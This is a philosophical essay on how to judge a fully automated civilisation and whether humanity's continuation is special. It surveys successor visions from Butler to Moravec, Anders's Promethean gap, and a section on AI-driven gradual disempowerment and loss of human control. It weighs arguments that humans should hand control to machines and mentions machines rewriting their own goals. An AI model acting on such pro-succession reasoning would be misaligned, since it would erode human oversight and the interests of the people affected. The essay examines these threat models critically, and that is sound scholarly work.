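# Judging a fully automated civilisation, and whether humanity's continuation is special

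## The question and the futures that test it

An automated civilisation is a society in which machines carry out production, research, upkeep and decisions without needing human work or consent. No such society exists, but writers have speculated about one since the 1860s, at first mostly as a forecast. Philosophers now also treat it as a problem in ethics. The question is how to judge such a society if the machines keep everything running while humans have become bystanders or disappeared.

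People tend to treat three questions about a fully automated civilisation as one. The first is whether to judge it by the values of present-day humans, by the machines' own values, or by a standard that depends on nobody's approval, if there is one. The second is whether the world would lose anything of value if humans no longer took part. The third is whether any such loss would matter because humanity is special in its own right, or only because it is dear to us.

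When a family's old dog dies, they lose something that a new dog can't replace. Yet nobody would infer from their grief that this dog mattered more than all others. Humanity may matter to human beings in roughly the same way. It may also be worth much more than that, and human attachment to it doesn't settle which is true. Someone could also think that humanity has enormous value but that a good successor, meaning any being or system that takes humanity's place, would have just as much.

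### Five futures

Fixed cases make it harder to switch from one question to another without noticing. The five below share the same technology but differ in who is there, who decides, and what goes on inside the machines.

| Future | Humans | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| A | Live in the automated world and direct it | Do the work under human direction |
| B | Live in the automated world but no longer direct it | Do the work and make the decisions |
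| C | Have died out | Have experience and carry on human culture |
| D | Have died out | Have experience but alien values |
| E | Have died out | Have no experience |

Experience here means phenomenal consciousness, which a creature has if there is something it is like to be that creature. A person tasting coffee has it, while the cup presumably does not.

A and B differ only in who directs affairs. The people in B may eat, travel and fall in love just as the people in A do, so anyone who thinks B is worse must either value control for itself or distrust what will happen without it. In C there are no humans, but as much as possible of what they made remains, including their languages, music and half-finished sciences. In D there are still minds for whom things can go well or badly, but they may spend their existence on projects that no human would see the point of.

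Future E leaves open what the machines do. They might cover the planets with identical factories. Or they might stage every Mozart opera to full houses, so that no visitor could tell E from C. The second version is the harder test, because it differs from C only in that nobody experiences the music.

The table leaves out how the humans in C, D and E died out. A massacre and a long decline in births can both end in extinction, but some of the views below imply opposite judgments of the two.

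### What "intrinsically special" could mean

Well-being is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A father who works nights to pay for his daughter's studies may improve her life but make his own worse. Experience does not guarantee well-being. An hour of toothache, for example, is an experience that does the person who has it no good.

Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. A bus ticket has instrumental value because it lets you ride the bus, and it loses that value once the bus leaves. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake. An afternoon with an old friend may have final value even if it serves no further purpose.

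Philosophers often say "intrinsic value" when they mean final value, the value a thing has "for its own sake". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reports both this usage and another, in which the term means the value a thing has "in itself". The difference matters a great deal for the fate of humanity. In the tradition of G. E. Moore, intrinsic value depends only on a thing's internal properties. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, argue that a thing can deserve to be valued for its own sake because of its relations to other things, a claim they also find in Christine Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill.

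A widow's wedding ring and an atom-for-atom duplicate have the same internal properties and so the same intrinsic value. If she is right to treasure the original for its own sake, and not merely as an aid to memory, then its history gives it a value the duplicate lacks.

A defender of the older view can answer that the value belongs to a state of affairs, *this ring having been worn through that marriage*, rather than to the ring itself, and that the history is internal to that state. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think the state matters because the ring does, not the other way round. They suspect that the wish to reduce the value of things to the value of states comes from a mistaken belief that the right response to value is always to prefer or promote something. People do promote states of affairs, but they also cherish and look after particular things, and someone who cherishes a thing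 is not indifferent to exchanging it for an equally good one.

The phrase "intrinsically special" can therefore make three different claims about humanity.

- **Valuable through internal properties.** Humanity matters because of what humans are like: they reason, feel, and act on moral grounds. Any successor with the same properties would matter in the same way, so a defender of this reading may find that Future C loses nothing.
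- **Valuable for its own sake.** This value may rest on internal properties, but it may also rest on history, for instance on an unbroken chain of parents and children. The machines of Future C could then equal humans in every capacity and still not replace them.
- **Valuable to us.** Humanity matters because humans care about it. That can give humans weighty reasons to protect it and give an impartial outsider none.

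Even on the first two readings, "special" means more than "valuable". A banknote is valuable, but any other note of the same amount can replace it. To call humanity special in this sense is to say that no successor could make up for its absence, and showing that humanity has value is not enough to establish that.

### From Butler to Minsky

The idea of machine successors is nearly as old as Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, later the author of the novel *Erewhon*, published a letter under the name Cellarius in the Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper the Press. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treats machinery as a new kingdom of life beside plants and animals, with its own lines of descent. The pocket watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Butler considered what will succeed man as master of the earth and answered that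 "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

Butler expected the machines to surpass us in self-control as well as in power. Humans would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be better off, since the machines would need their services and so treat them kindly. That is very nearly Future B. But the letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. The tone is playful, and it would be a mistake to extract a doctrine from it. Still, the call is consistent with his prediction only if something besides well-being counts, because he thought tame humans would probably live better than wild ones.

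In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal imagined humans turning into the successors themselves, unlike Butler, who imagined two separate races. After a long ordinary life, a person would give up the body and continue as a brain in a rigid cylinder, wired to artificial senses and limbs. Brains would then join into compound minds that outlived their members, and synthetic parts would gradually replace the living cells without breaking the continuity of consciousness. Bernal called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and expected the original human line to dwindle to a relic.

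Bernal also suggested that the scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, might transform themselves and leave for space, while the rest kept the earth as a "human zoo" run so cleverly that its inhabitants never noticed. He gave about an even chance to a general transformation of humanity into one or more new species, but he put no odds on the split. He thought the balance was against it in his own day, partly because scientists still felt at one with the rest of mankind, but he expected such obstacles to weaken with time. The zoo is a darker version of Future B than Butler's because the people in it believe they are free.

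Bernal also saw the difficulty of judging the future by present standards. He admitted that his programme must look pointless from the present, but he doubted that an educated Athenian would have thought modern civilisation a worthy culmination of his efforts. People want something, change in the course of getting it, and then want something else. The comparison gives reason to doubt that present tastes are final, but it does not show that the Athenian would have been wrong. Bernal offered no way to tell improvement from mere change.

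In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described an economy of fully automated companies. Their taxes fund a pension for every human, and the retirement age gradually falls towards birth. Only humans can ever vote, and obeying the law is one of the goals built into the companies' software. This arrangement is Future A. Away from Earth, machines and converted humans rewrite themselves without voters to restrain them. Each keeps a core of rarely changed principles, and over time selection determines which principles spread.

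That process could lead to Future D. Moravec was fairly hopeful that decency would survive it, because a reputation for honest dealing is useful among beings that live for ages and remember everyone. But a good reputation matters most to those who have something to trade, and he writes in the same essay that humans who stay too long on slow Earth before converting may routinely become raw material for somebody else.

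None of this troubled him much. In the synopsis of his 1998 book *Robot*, he called the machines our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form", and advised humanity to give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial-intelligence research, had answered the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) with "Yes, but they will be our children". Minsky saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them", since he expected people to replace their bodies and brains piece by piece.

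He dismissed the suggestion that machines might lack consciousness. He wrote that every argument for a missing ingredient assumes the magical spark it sets out to prove. If a machine shifted from one way of seeing a problem to another as flexibly as a person does, he argued, you would certainly think it conscious. You probably would, but you could be wrong, and how we should judge the opera houses of Future E depends on whether such machines really are conscious.

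Both men rely heavily on the talk of children, which the political theorist Charles Rubin (2003) criticised in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*. He argues that Moravec's machines design themselves, so they need not keep anything from their makers, and that the wishes that make a machine existence sound attractive, such as perfect health or endless life, come from biological limits the machines will not have. What humans find good about the machines' world may have nothing to do with what the machines consider good. Rubin concludes that the superiority of their world remains "an open question". This removes a reason for humans to step aside, but if he is right about how foreign the machines would be, it is also an open question whether their world would be worse.

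### Three views of extinction

In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres sorted views on human extinction into three families. The classification depends on the distinction between *Going Extinct*, the process in which people disappear, and *Being Extinct*, the condition that follows. Almost everyone accepts that Going Extinct is bad insofar as it causes suffering or early death. People disagree about what, if anything, Being Extinct adds.

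On an equivalence view, human extinction is bad only insofar as the process of going extinct is bad. Torres holds a qualified version. An equivalence theorist has to know how humanity ended in Future C before judging that ending. If people freely stopped having children and the last of them lived out comfortable lives, their extinction was not bad. If the machines killed eight billion people, it was the worst catastrophe possible, and the machines' later concerts do not make up for it. Some cases fall in between, because people who know they are the last generation may despair even when nobody harms them. In Future C they would know that machines would carry on their songs and sciences, which might ease the despair for some but deepen it for others.

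Further-loss theorists hold that Being Extinct can be bad in itself, or bad because of what it rules out. Torres's best-known example is Derek Parfit, who compared peace with a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second would eliminate humanity's entire future.

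Future C divides this family. A total utilitarian, who adds up well-being wherever it occurs, will see no further loss if the machines' lives go well enough, and may see a large gain. Those who regret that humanity would leave its science unfinished can take comfort, since the machines will continue it. For those who fear that the universe would lose its only moral agents, the verdict depends on whether the machines act for moral reasons. But a person who values friendship and laughter *as things humans do* will count their end as a loss however well the machines perform. Philosophers also have no agreed meaning for "humanity", as Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’*, and on the broadest definitions the machines of Future C would be human.

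Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct is better than carrying on, though most of them condemn any violent means of bringing it about. Their verdict on Future C depends on their reasons for wanting extinction. Philosophical pessimists object to existence because it is full of suffering, so they would see little improvement if new creatures suffered in our place. For this reason, the nineteenth-century German pessimist Eduard von Hartmann hoped for the end of all life in the universe. Those who want humans gone for the sake of the biosphere would judge Future C by what the machines do to the forests and seas.

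In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres also applies the label to people who want a superior posthuman species to replace *Homo sapiens*. Many of them would indignantly reject it and say they are trying to prevent extinction. They and supporters of the philosopher Derek Shiller's thesis could welcome Future C. Shiller argues that humanity should make way for artificial creatures once these can live much better lives at lower cost.

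Future B falls outside the scheme because humanity does not die out in it. Butler's contented domestic humans and the inhabitants of Bernal's zoo have descendants, comfort and a culture of their own. If something has gone wrong for them, the problem is their relation to a world that their ancestors built and that they can no longer control.

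## How technology outgrows human capacities

People can lose control of something they built even if no one takes it from them. The German Jewish philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) thought this was already happening in the mid-twentieth century. His main work, *The Outdatedness of Human Beings*, was published in German in two volumes, in 1956 and 1980. Its central idea is the Promethean gap, the growing distance between what humans can make and what they can imagine, feel and take responsibility for.

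### The Promethean gap

In Greek myth, the Titan Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humans. Anders thought that modern people had become Titans, but only as producers. Their capacity to imagine, feel and take responsibility had hardly grown. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, identifies four gaps in Anders's 1956 volume: between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between the machine and the human body. An engineer can calculate the force of a bomb without being able to picture the city afterwards, and the crew that drops it can kill a hundred thousand people but cannot mourn them. A railway clerk may know where the trains are going and still sleep soundly. A fighter aircraft can make turns that would knock out its pilot.

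Anders held that some human faculties can stretch further than others. Production stretches furthest because each round can equip the next, which is why, in *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II*, he dates the first real industrial revolution from the moment when machines began to make machines. Feeling does not build on itself in this way. A second death does not double the grief, and hardly anyone could feel the difference between a thousand deaths and a thousand and one.

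In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), Anders argued that crimes become easier to commit beyond a certain size, because inhibitions work only while people can picture what they are about to do. In his view, people have scruples about killing one man, fewer about shooting a hundred, and none about bombing a city. He also thought that someone could repent of one murder but not of a million.

Responsibility also disappears because a large undertaking is divided into many small jobs, and each participant sees only his own. All of them may work conscientiously and still produce something monstrous together. Anders compared such a participant to a hand, which can be neither brave nor cowardly. He thought people were also handing their remaining judgment to calculating machines, which find the best means to a goal without assessing whether the goal is worth having. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered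 Critical Theory of Technology*, retells Anders's story of General Douglas MacArthur feeding data into a computer to learn whether the United States should intervene in Korea. The computer could process only quantities, so dead people and ruined countries had to be entered as figures of profit and loss. Whether or not it happened that way, the story describes a real temptation, because people who have a calculated figure tend to neglect the questions that calculation can't answer.

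Hiroshima was the most extreme case because it involved all these gaps at once. A few men in an aircraft dropped a single bomb that thousands of others had helped to make, and nobody involved could have felt what they did together. The hydrogen bomb then extended the danger to the whole species. Anders divided history into three chapters: all men are mortal, all men are exterminable, and mankind as a whole is exterminable. He thought the last possibility threatened even the past. If humanity perished and left no memory in any being, he wrote, its struggles and loves would be as if they had never happened. In Future C the machines would remember, so the past would not be lost in this way. Future E is harder to classify, because nobody would remember anything even though its archives might be complete.

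The bombing supports Anders's theory only if a fuller imagination would have stopped it. Some of those responsible may have pictured the result well enough and judged it justified, in which case the cause was their judgment, or the war. Fuchs counts exaggeration among Anders's philosophical methods. The examples make the gap vivid, but they don't show how much of the harm it explains.

A simpler part of the theory, that modern machines do not look like what they do, stands up better. Anders observed that a hammer or a glove shows its purpose, but a nuclear reactor looks like any other factory. He mentions a European politician who toured a nuclear plant as if it were a shoe factory and asked on his way out what could possibly go wrong. Common sense fails here simply because people cannot tell from the plant's appearance what it does.

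### Promethean shame, and a complaint about class

Such a gap ought to frighten people, but Anders thought it often made them ashamed instead. *Promethean shame* is the embarrassment of a person who compares himself with well-made products and regrets having been born rather than manufactured. People who feel it will want to escape human limits and become more like machines, rather than bring machines back within those limits. Fuchs finds the same wish in present-day hopes of moving human minds into computers, and it is also evident in Bernal's vision of brains kept in cylinders.

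But someone who wants to live longer need not be ashamed of having a body. Anders himself came to doubt that people feel such shame. In a footnote to his 1979 introduction, he imagined ticket sellers getting their jobs back from the machines that had replaced them. On his theory, they should feel ashamed of working less efficiently than a machine, but he admitted he had never met this kind of shame and might have to withdraw the theory. He kept only the claim that their position was humiliating, whatever they felt about it.

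The gap between what humans produce and what they can grasp is supposed to affect everyone, regardless of rank. Dawsey objects from the left that this ignores the difference between those who own the factories and those who work in them, along with the profits that determine what the factories make. Anders did not ignore profit entirely. In another footnote he accused the American heavy-industry lobby of using false statistics about Soviet arms to create demand for its own. Still, the objection is a good one. An arms manufacturer and a machinist may be equally unable to imagine a burning city, but only the manufacturer had much say in whether to build the bomb. Where this is so, what looks like a limit of the human soul is partly a result of who makes the decisions.

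### Minds shaped by small groups

An evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that helped a creature's ancestors no longer helps in its current surroundings. A craving for sugar helped people who rarely found any, but it harms people who can easily buy it. This happened because people's surroundings changed faster than natural selection could change the craving.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu apply this to morality. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, they point out that for nearly all of human history, people lived in societies small enough for everyone to know everyone, with tools that affected only the neighbourhood and the near future. They hypothesise that human moral psychology still fits those conditions. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, they suggest this is because morality evolved to help small cooperative groups compete for resources. Creatures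 with that history will care far more about a neighbour's child than about a stranger's great-grandchild.

Anders's account doesn't depend on evolutionary history. Beings with no ancestors would still have a Promethean gap if they could build more than they could imagine. The two accounts therefore need different evidence. Anders has to show that imagination and feeling stop growing at some point while production keeps growing, and that people do worse things as a result. A mismatch theorist has to show what ancestral life was like, that selection in those conditions produced the disposition, and that the disposition now does harm. The role of selection is the hardest to establish, and philosophers and biologists have argued for decades about how to do it.

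The origin of a human disposition may not matter much morally. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* argues that the important questions are forward-looking: whether a disposition is undesirable, and whether and how people can change it. Knowing its origin doesn't settle either question. For example, short sight is partly inherited, but glasses correct it.

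### The power to harm

Persson and Savulescu (2012) also make a claim that could hold even if the evolutionary story fails. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of their book *Unfit for the Future*, they argue that the human power to act has outgrown spontaneous human morality, creating a "dangerous mismatch". People care too little about strangers, especially large numbers of them, and prefer the near future to the distant one. People also feel little responsibility for what they fail to do, or for harm to which they contribute only a small share.

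The argument has one part about villains and another about ordinary people. The part about villains starts from the observation that doing great harm is much easier than doing equally great good. In the middle of the last century, a handful of states gained the power to destroy the world. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* warns that perhaps millions of people will gain that power in this century.

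Small individual risks add up when many people have the means. Suppose a million people have them, and each has one chance in a million of using them, independently of the others. With *n* people and a chance *p* for each, the chance that at least one does it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 63 per cent in this case. Halving everybody's chance only lowers it to about 39 per cent. This supports the worry, but it is also a problem for anyone who hopes to remove the danger by making people better on average, because the risk would hardly change if almost everybody improved but the few dangerous people stayed as they were.

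Persson and Savulescu offer a good deal of evidence for the part of their argument about ordinary people, which concerns problems such as climate change and poverty. Rich countries have long had the means to prevent much of the starvation and disease in poor ones but have not fully used them. Moral teaching seems to have achieved only modest results compared with science in the 2,500 years since its first great teachers. Anyone can learn to operate a powerful device fairly quickly, but each generation has to learn to be decent from the beginning, and people can unlearn it fast, as they did in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

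Not all of this points to weak morals. The authors themselves describe the problem of hydrogen-powered cars: few people buy them because they are expensive and there are few filling stations, and nobody builds filling stations or cuts the price because few people buy the cars. A perfectly unselfish driver would face the same problem, because he has no means of acting together with others. The comparison of moral with technical progress is also loose, since the two have no common unit. We can say that computers are a million times faster than they were, but not that people are a million times less cruel, or ought to be.

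### Whether institutions can keep up

Nobody has to feel a million deaths to prevent them. A health ministry can count cases, buy vaccine and send it to the right towns even if the minister feels little for the victims. An engineer who can't picture the forces in a bridge can calculate them. Groups have always used tools and institutions to do what no member could do alone. The gap between what humans make and what any one person can feel or imagine could therefore keep growing while societies manage their products as well as before, or better.

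The psychologist Steven Pinker credits improved reasoning with a fall in violence in the second half of the twentieth century: fewer large wars, fewer murders, milder punishments and less cruelty to animals. If he is right about the facts, morals improved during the same decades in which the power to destroy grew fastest. Persson and Savulescu grant that reasoning may have been the main force behind these improvements. But they deny that it could have been enough without sympathy and a sense of justice, since a clever egoist who finds an injured stranger in the wilderness has every reason to rob him. That seems correct, but it shows only that sympathy was necessary, not that people have too little of it for modern institutions to work with.

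Their better reply is that institutions depend on people's motives, since someone has to vote for the tax that pays for the vaccine. They note that past societies which restrained themselves in time were either very small, with people who knew and trusted one another, or ruled by a wise dictator, and that the world is neither. A reply in Anders's spirit would be less comfortable, because he thinks responsibility also gets lost in institutions. A ministry can distribute vaccines because it divides the labour, but when a war office divides its labour, each person's share of the guilt becomes too small to notice.

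The objection refutes the claim that the gap *must* widen. The gap's width at any given time depends on what people have built to cope with their other inventions, and they have sometimes coped well. But this does not guarantee that they will keep coping, and a good average record means little where one failure would be final. The kind of help a tool gives also matters. A telescope extends an astronomer's sight because she still does the looking, whereas a computer that gives a general an answer he cannot check increases his power without improving his understanding.

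### From gap to automation

Tools like the general's are how a shortfall in human capacity leads to an automated civilisation. Suppose a warehouse receives more orders than its staff can fetch, so the owner buys robots that bring the shelves to the packers. The robots don't need light, heating or wide aisles, so the next warehouse is built dark and narrow, with floor markings that only a robot can read. A person who walks in is a hazard, so the whole system must stop until they leave. People were at first too slow for one task, but now their presence costs the owner money, even though they haven't become any less able.

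Anders describes every stage of this process, from a task that exceeds human speed or grasp to a world in which people are in the way. By 1979 he had noticed that some computers produced more information than people could use, and that their owners then looked for questions to fit the answers. He introduces his essay on radio and television, *The World as Phantom and as Matrix*, with a fable about a king who dislikes his son wandering off the main roads and gives him a carriage. The king tells his son that he no longer needs to walk, but means that he is forbidden to, and the boy soon loses the ability.

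Rebuilding the surroundings is the hardest stage to undo. Anders tells of unemployed workers in Molussia, the imaginary country of his parables, who stormed and occupied automated plants to get their work back. They failed because the plants had no place for human hands, and raw materials piled up at the gates. In 1978 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that the Japanese firm Kawasaki was boasting of an unmanned factory. Anders also noted that the English word *overmanned* describes workers as something a firm can have too much of. He was careful not to accuse managers of wanting unemployment. They wanted to keep their plants running, and unemployment resulted. He thought the few workers who kept their jobs would be watchmen, distinguished from people doing nothing only by their wages.

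People can stop at any of these stages, though stopping gets more expensive at later ones. Computers have long played chess better than any human, but people still play each other, because the point of a match is for the players to play it. Anders would have called such cases exceptions to what he saw as the rule of the age, "What can be made must be made". He feared the rule would lead to human cloning, but many countries have outlawed cloning humans. The pressure to make whatever is feasible is strong, but laws and tastes can sometimes limit it.

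Anders proposed the *workers' quotient* as a measure of how far the process had gone. It is the percentage of workers that a society needs to supply a hundred workers with everything they now regard as necessary. He believed that it was falling towards zero in the industrial countries, but he gave no figures. It is still a better measure than a list of what machines can do, since firms often keep employing people for tasks a machine could perform, and displaced workers often find other tasks. But we could learn little from it about who is in charge, because a society that needs very few workers might still be governed entirely by people who have retired.

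### Gradual disempowerment

Butler's domesticated humans were safe because the machines needed their services. Without that need, their comfort would depend on goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that artificial intelligence could remove this kind of need for humans, gradually eroding their influence over the economy, culture and the state until the damage amounted to an existential catastrophe. Existing trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a rebellion or a sudden breakthrough.

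A firm that needs workers has to pay them, and a firm that sells to workers has to make what they want. If machines do the work and firms sell mostly to other firms, production can grow without either tie to human wants. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents this part of the scenario as a flowchart in which capable systems spread, people lose economically viable jobs, and finally they cannot afford basic necessities. The flowchart contains no measurements, and its outcome depends on nobody redistributing the proceeds. Moravec's tax-funded pensions would prevent the last step.

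Culture has also depended on people. A tune that nobody wanted to sing died out. Once machines compose, recommend and respond to one another's work, a style or belief can spread without benefiting the people who encounter it. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and a ruler whose soldiers may refuse to shoot has to bargain with them. Once machines can fight and do the paperwork, rulers lose that reason to bargain. In all three cases, competition determines what survives, whether or not it benefits people.

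These losses can also make one another worse. People without an income have little to offer a politician, and people whose news comes from machines may not know what to demand. Moravec gave only humans the vote, but that protects them only as far as they understand what their votes will do, and Anders thought technology had outgrown that understanding.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. A person on Moravec's pension might be much richer than anyone today while owning a tiny and shrinking part of the world. His loss would be relative, but it would become absolute if he could no longer secure food and shelter by any means of his own. Most people would agree that the absolute loss is terrible. Whether the relative loss is bad at all is the same question that divides people over Future B. The mechanism explains how a society could move from A to B without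 anyone choosing to, but it doesn't settle that question.

Critics have challenged both the forecast and the idea of control behind it. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in artificial intelligence. The incentives work only while machines keep getting better or cheaper than people. If progress stalled for a generation, firms would still need humans for whatever the machines could not do, and voters and courts would have time to respond. The objection doesn't refute the mechanism, but it shows that the outcome doesn't follow from incentives alone.

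It is also unclear what humans would lose. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can keep control without directing the machines at every step. An airline passenger doesn't fly the plane, but she decides to go to Rome and gets there. She would lose control if she could no longer change her mind about going, or if the airline decided for her that she wanted to go. The inhabitants of Bernal's zoo achieve many everyday goals, such as enjoying dinner and poetry, but they can't set any goal for their civilisation.

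Chin and colleagues add that humans can lose some control to systems far less capable than a superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. That makes the danger more believable but less distinctive. Peasants in an empire and residents of a town with one employer also had little say over the economy or the state. Dawsey's complaint about Anders applies here too, because "human influence" is a total that doesn't show how unequally people have shared it. Automation might first shift influence from the many to the few who own the machines. If those owners later lost it too, most people would have lost their influence long before humanity as a whole lost control.

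### Three responses

When technology outgrows human capacities, people can improve their capacities, slow the technology down, or hand control to machines. Writers on this gap have recommended all three. The gap alone doesn't determine which to choose. The choice also depends on what people want to achieve, who else would be affected, what they think of the machines that would take over, and whether they would rather keep control themselves.

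Anders called for exercises to enlarge the moral imagination until people could feel what they were able to do. He admitted that nobody knew whether feelings could stretch so far, and thought only repeated attempts would tell. Persson and Savulescu doubt that traditional moral education can work in time. They want research into *moral bioenhancement*, the use of drugs or genetic engineering to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They regard it as one measure among several and concede that the research is in its infancy. Another difficulty is that morally imperfect people would have to administer it. John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, argues that moral enhancement must largely consist of improving people's thinking.

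Even if such a treatment worked, whether to take it would still be an open question. Anders wanted people to expand their capacity to feel, but he regarded engineering improved humans as a sacrilege, even if it produced musical and mathematical geniuses. He agrees with Persson and Savulescu that technology has outgrown human capacities, but they disagree about what people may do to themselves to close the gap. Agreeing on every fact about human psychology would not settle that disagreement.

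Another way to close the gap is to limit technology, and Butler's call to destroy every machine is the extreme version. Anders thought it foolish to sneer at the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, because those who sneer usually assume that technical progress is social progress. He was right to reject that assumption, but narrowing the gap isn't always an improvement either. A society without vaccines or weather forecasts would have fewer products that exceeded its understanding, but more of its children would die. A hydrogen bomb and a dialysis machine may be equally hard to understand, but nobody would be equally willing to give up both, so which technologies to limit depends on how each one helps and harms people.

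The gap seems to show that humans are no longer fit to run what they have made, but that is no evidence that machines are fit to run it. This is a problem for the argument that humans should hand over control, and for Moravec's advice to bow out, which relies on a similar thought. Machines take over because they are faster and can handle more information, while the faculties that Anders thought were lagging behind were imagination, feeling and responsibility. A machine may or may not have those. If it doesn't, the handover leaves the original deficiency in place and removes the people who might have noticed it. Political Theology's *on the soul and its discontents* describes how people faced with ChatGPT or even a spelling checker go blank and defer to it almost automatically, which does not test whether the machine is fit to take over.

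Even an excellent record would not settle whether machines should run a civilisation. If they kept the power on, prevented wars and delivered goods reliably, people could still ask whether the machines were pursuing the right ends, or whether these benefits justified giving up deciding for themselves. Comparing human and machine management requires a standard, and the machines may not share ours.

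## Whether a civilisation can be judged by its own values

Judging a machine civilisation by its own values assumes that it has values, and a system can be busy and effective without having any. If the machines do have a standard and it differs from ours, using theirs may seem fairer, just as it would be unfair to judge a chess club by how well it plays football.

### What it takes to have values

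A heart has a function, which is to pump blood, and a thermostat has a target, such as twenty degrees. If the heart stops, that is bad for the patient, and if the room goes cold, that is bad for the people in it. But the heart and the thermostat have no point of view from which either could be bad.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street describes several steps between a reflex and a value. When a hand jerks back from a hot stove, or a Venus flytrap closes on an insect, a mechanism links a circumstance to a useful response. A chimpanzee whose neighbour has groomed it seems to go further and feel that the favour calls for one in return. Human beings can also put that thought into words, question it and decide that they were wrong. Street calls only this last capacity full-fledged evaluative judgement.

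A system has values only if it treats some things as reasons for others, and it has them in the full sense only if it can also ask whether those reasons are good ones. Acting as though it were maximising something is not enough, because we can describe almost anything that way. For example, a program might pick apples over bananas, bananas over cherries, and cherries over apples. No ranking of the three fruits fits these choices. We can still write a function that gives the top score to whatever the program picks from each pair, but the function only repeats what the program did.

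The machines in Futures C and D pass this test because, by stipulation, they carry on human culture or hold alien values. Future E is a harder case. Street describes even the simplest kind of valuing as an experience, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its young. But she allows in a note that natural selection may have favoured the underlying information processing, with the experience as a by-product. If the processing alone is enough for valuing, Future E may have values. Otherwise it has only functions and targets, as a thermostat does.

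A civilisation may also lack values of its own even though its members have them, just as a traffic jam has no aims although every driver in it wants to get home. The competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe could produce such a society, in which every firm and program pursues something but nobody has chosen the overall direction. It would have values of its own only if its members could ask whether its activities were worthwhile and their answer could change them. Human societies meet this condition only some of the time.

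### Four standards

A civilisation could be judged by its own values, meaning the values of whoever directs it. It could also be judged by present human values, on which people disagree a good deal, or by idealised human values, the ones people would hold if they were fully informed and had reflected carefully. *What Is Moral Relativism?* (Harman 1978) discusses a formula of this last kind, suggested by Richard Brandt, in which calling an act wrong means that I would feel obliged not to do it if I were normal, impartial and fully informed.

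The remaining standard is stance-independent value, which does not depend on what anyone, actual or idealised, approves of. It can still depend on what someone values, as Street shows with the example of Hitler. He would not have been depraved if he had cared about peace and human rights. But given what he did value, a believer in stance-independent value holds that he was depraved whatever anyone thinks, now or after reflection. In the same way, how good Future D is might depend on what its machines enjoy without depending on anybody's verdict.

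The table below assumes that in each future, those in charge get what they want. Judging a future by a stance-independent standard requires a theory of what has stance-independent value, so the last column uses a simple one as an example, that only well-being does.

| Future | Its own values | Present human values | Idealised human values | Stance-independent value, if only well-being has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
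| A | Full marks | High, with quarrels over what the humans choose | High, unless reflection would condemn their aims | As high as the lives are good |
| B | Full marks from the machines, perhaps not from the humans | Divided, because people have comfort without control | Depends on whether people would still prize self-government | As high as the lives are good |
| C | Full marks | Divided, because the culture survives but the people do not | Depends on whether people would still mind their own absence | As high as the lives are good, possibly above A |
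| D | Full marks | Low | Uncertain, since people might come to see the point of it | As high as the lives are good, possibly above A |
| E | Full marks, if it has values at all | Very low for most people | Low, unless people would stop caring about experience | None |

The entries for present human values are guesses about what most people would say. The last column would change with the theory. If self-government also had stance-independent value, B would rank below an equally happy A. If beautiful things had such value even with nobody to enjoy them, E could score well.

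### Full marks for everyone

Every successful civilisation does equally well by its own standard. Let V(A, D) be Future D's score by the values of Future A, where 1 is the best possible outcome by those values. If both futures achieve their aims completely, then V(A, A) = 1 and V(D, D) = 1. A civilisation devoted to torture would also score 1 by its own values if it achieved its aims completely. These equal scores do not show that the outcomes are equally good, just as full marks for two pupils who each set and mark their own exam would not show that they know equally much.

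The standard does separate success from failure, but it perversely rewards easy goals. A civilisation that wants only to keep one boulder in place will score 1 without effort, while one that tries to cure every disease and cures nineteen in twenty will score less. The second civilisation could raise its score by no longer caring about the remaining diseases, and machines able to rewrite their own goals might find that easier than curing them.

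Letting the civilisations judge one another doesn't help much. Future A would probably rank above Future D by A's values and below it by D's. To combine the two sets of scores, we would need to know how much one unit on A's scale is worth on D's. Neither set of values includes a conversion rate, so choosing one means relying on another standard.

A civilisation's own values can still matter a great deal to somebody who judges it by a different standard. If the machines of Future D live exactly as they want to, that may be part of what makes their lives go well, and a person who cares about well-being will count it in their favour. That person takes the machines' values into account as facts about the civilisation, but doesn't use them to decide how much each fact matters.

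### What criticism from inside can do

A critic who accepts all of a civilisation's aims can still find plenty wrong with it. The simplest fault is that it fails to achieve them. Suppose the machines of Future C want to keep human music alive, but after a thousand years of copying, their scores of Mozart contain wrong notes that nobody notices. Anyone who still has the old scores can show them that they are failing by their own standards.

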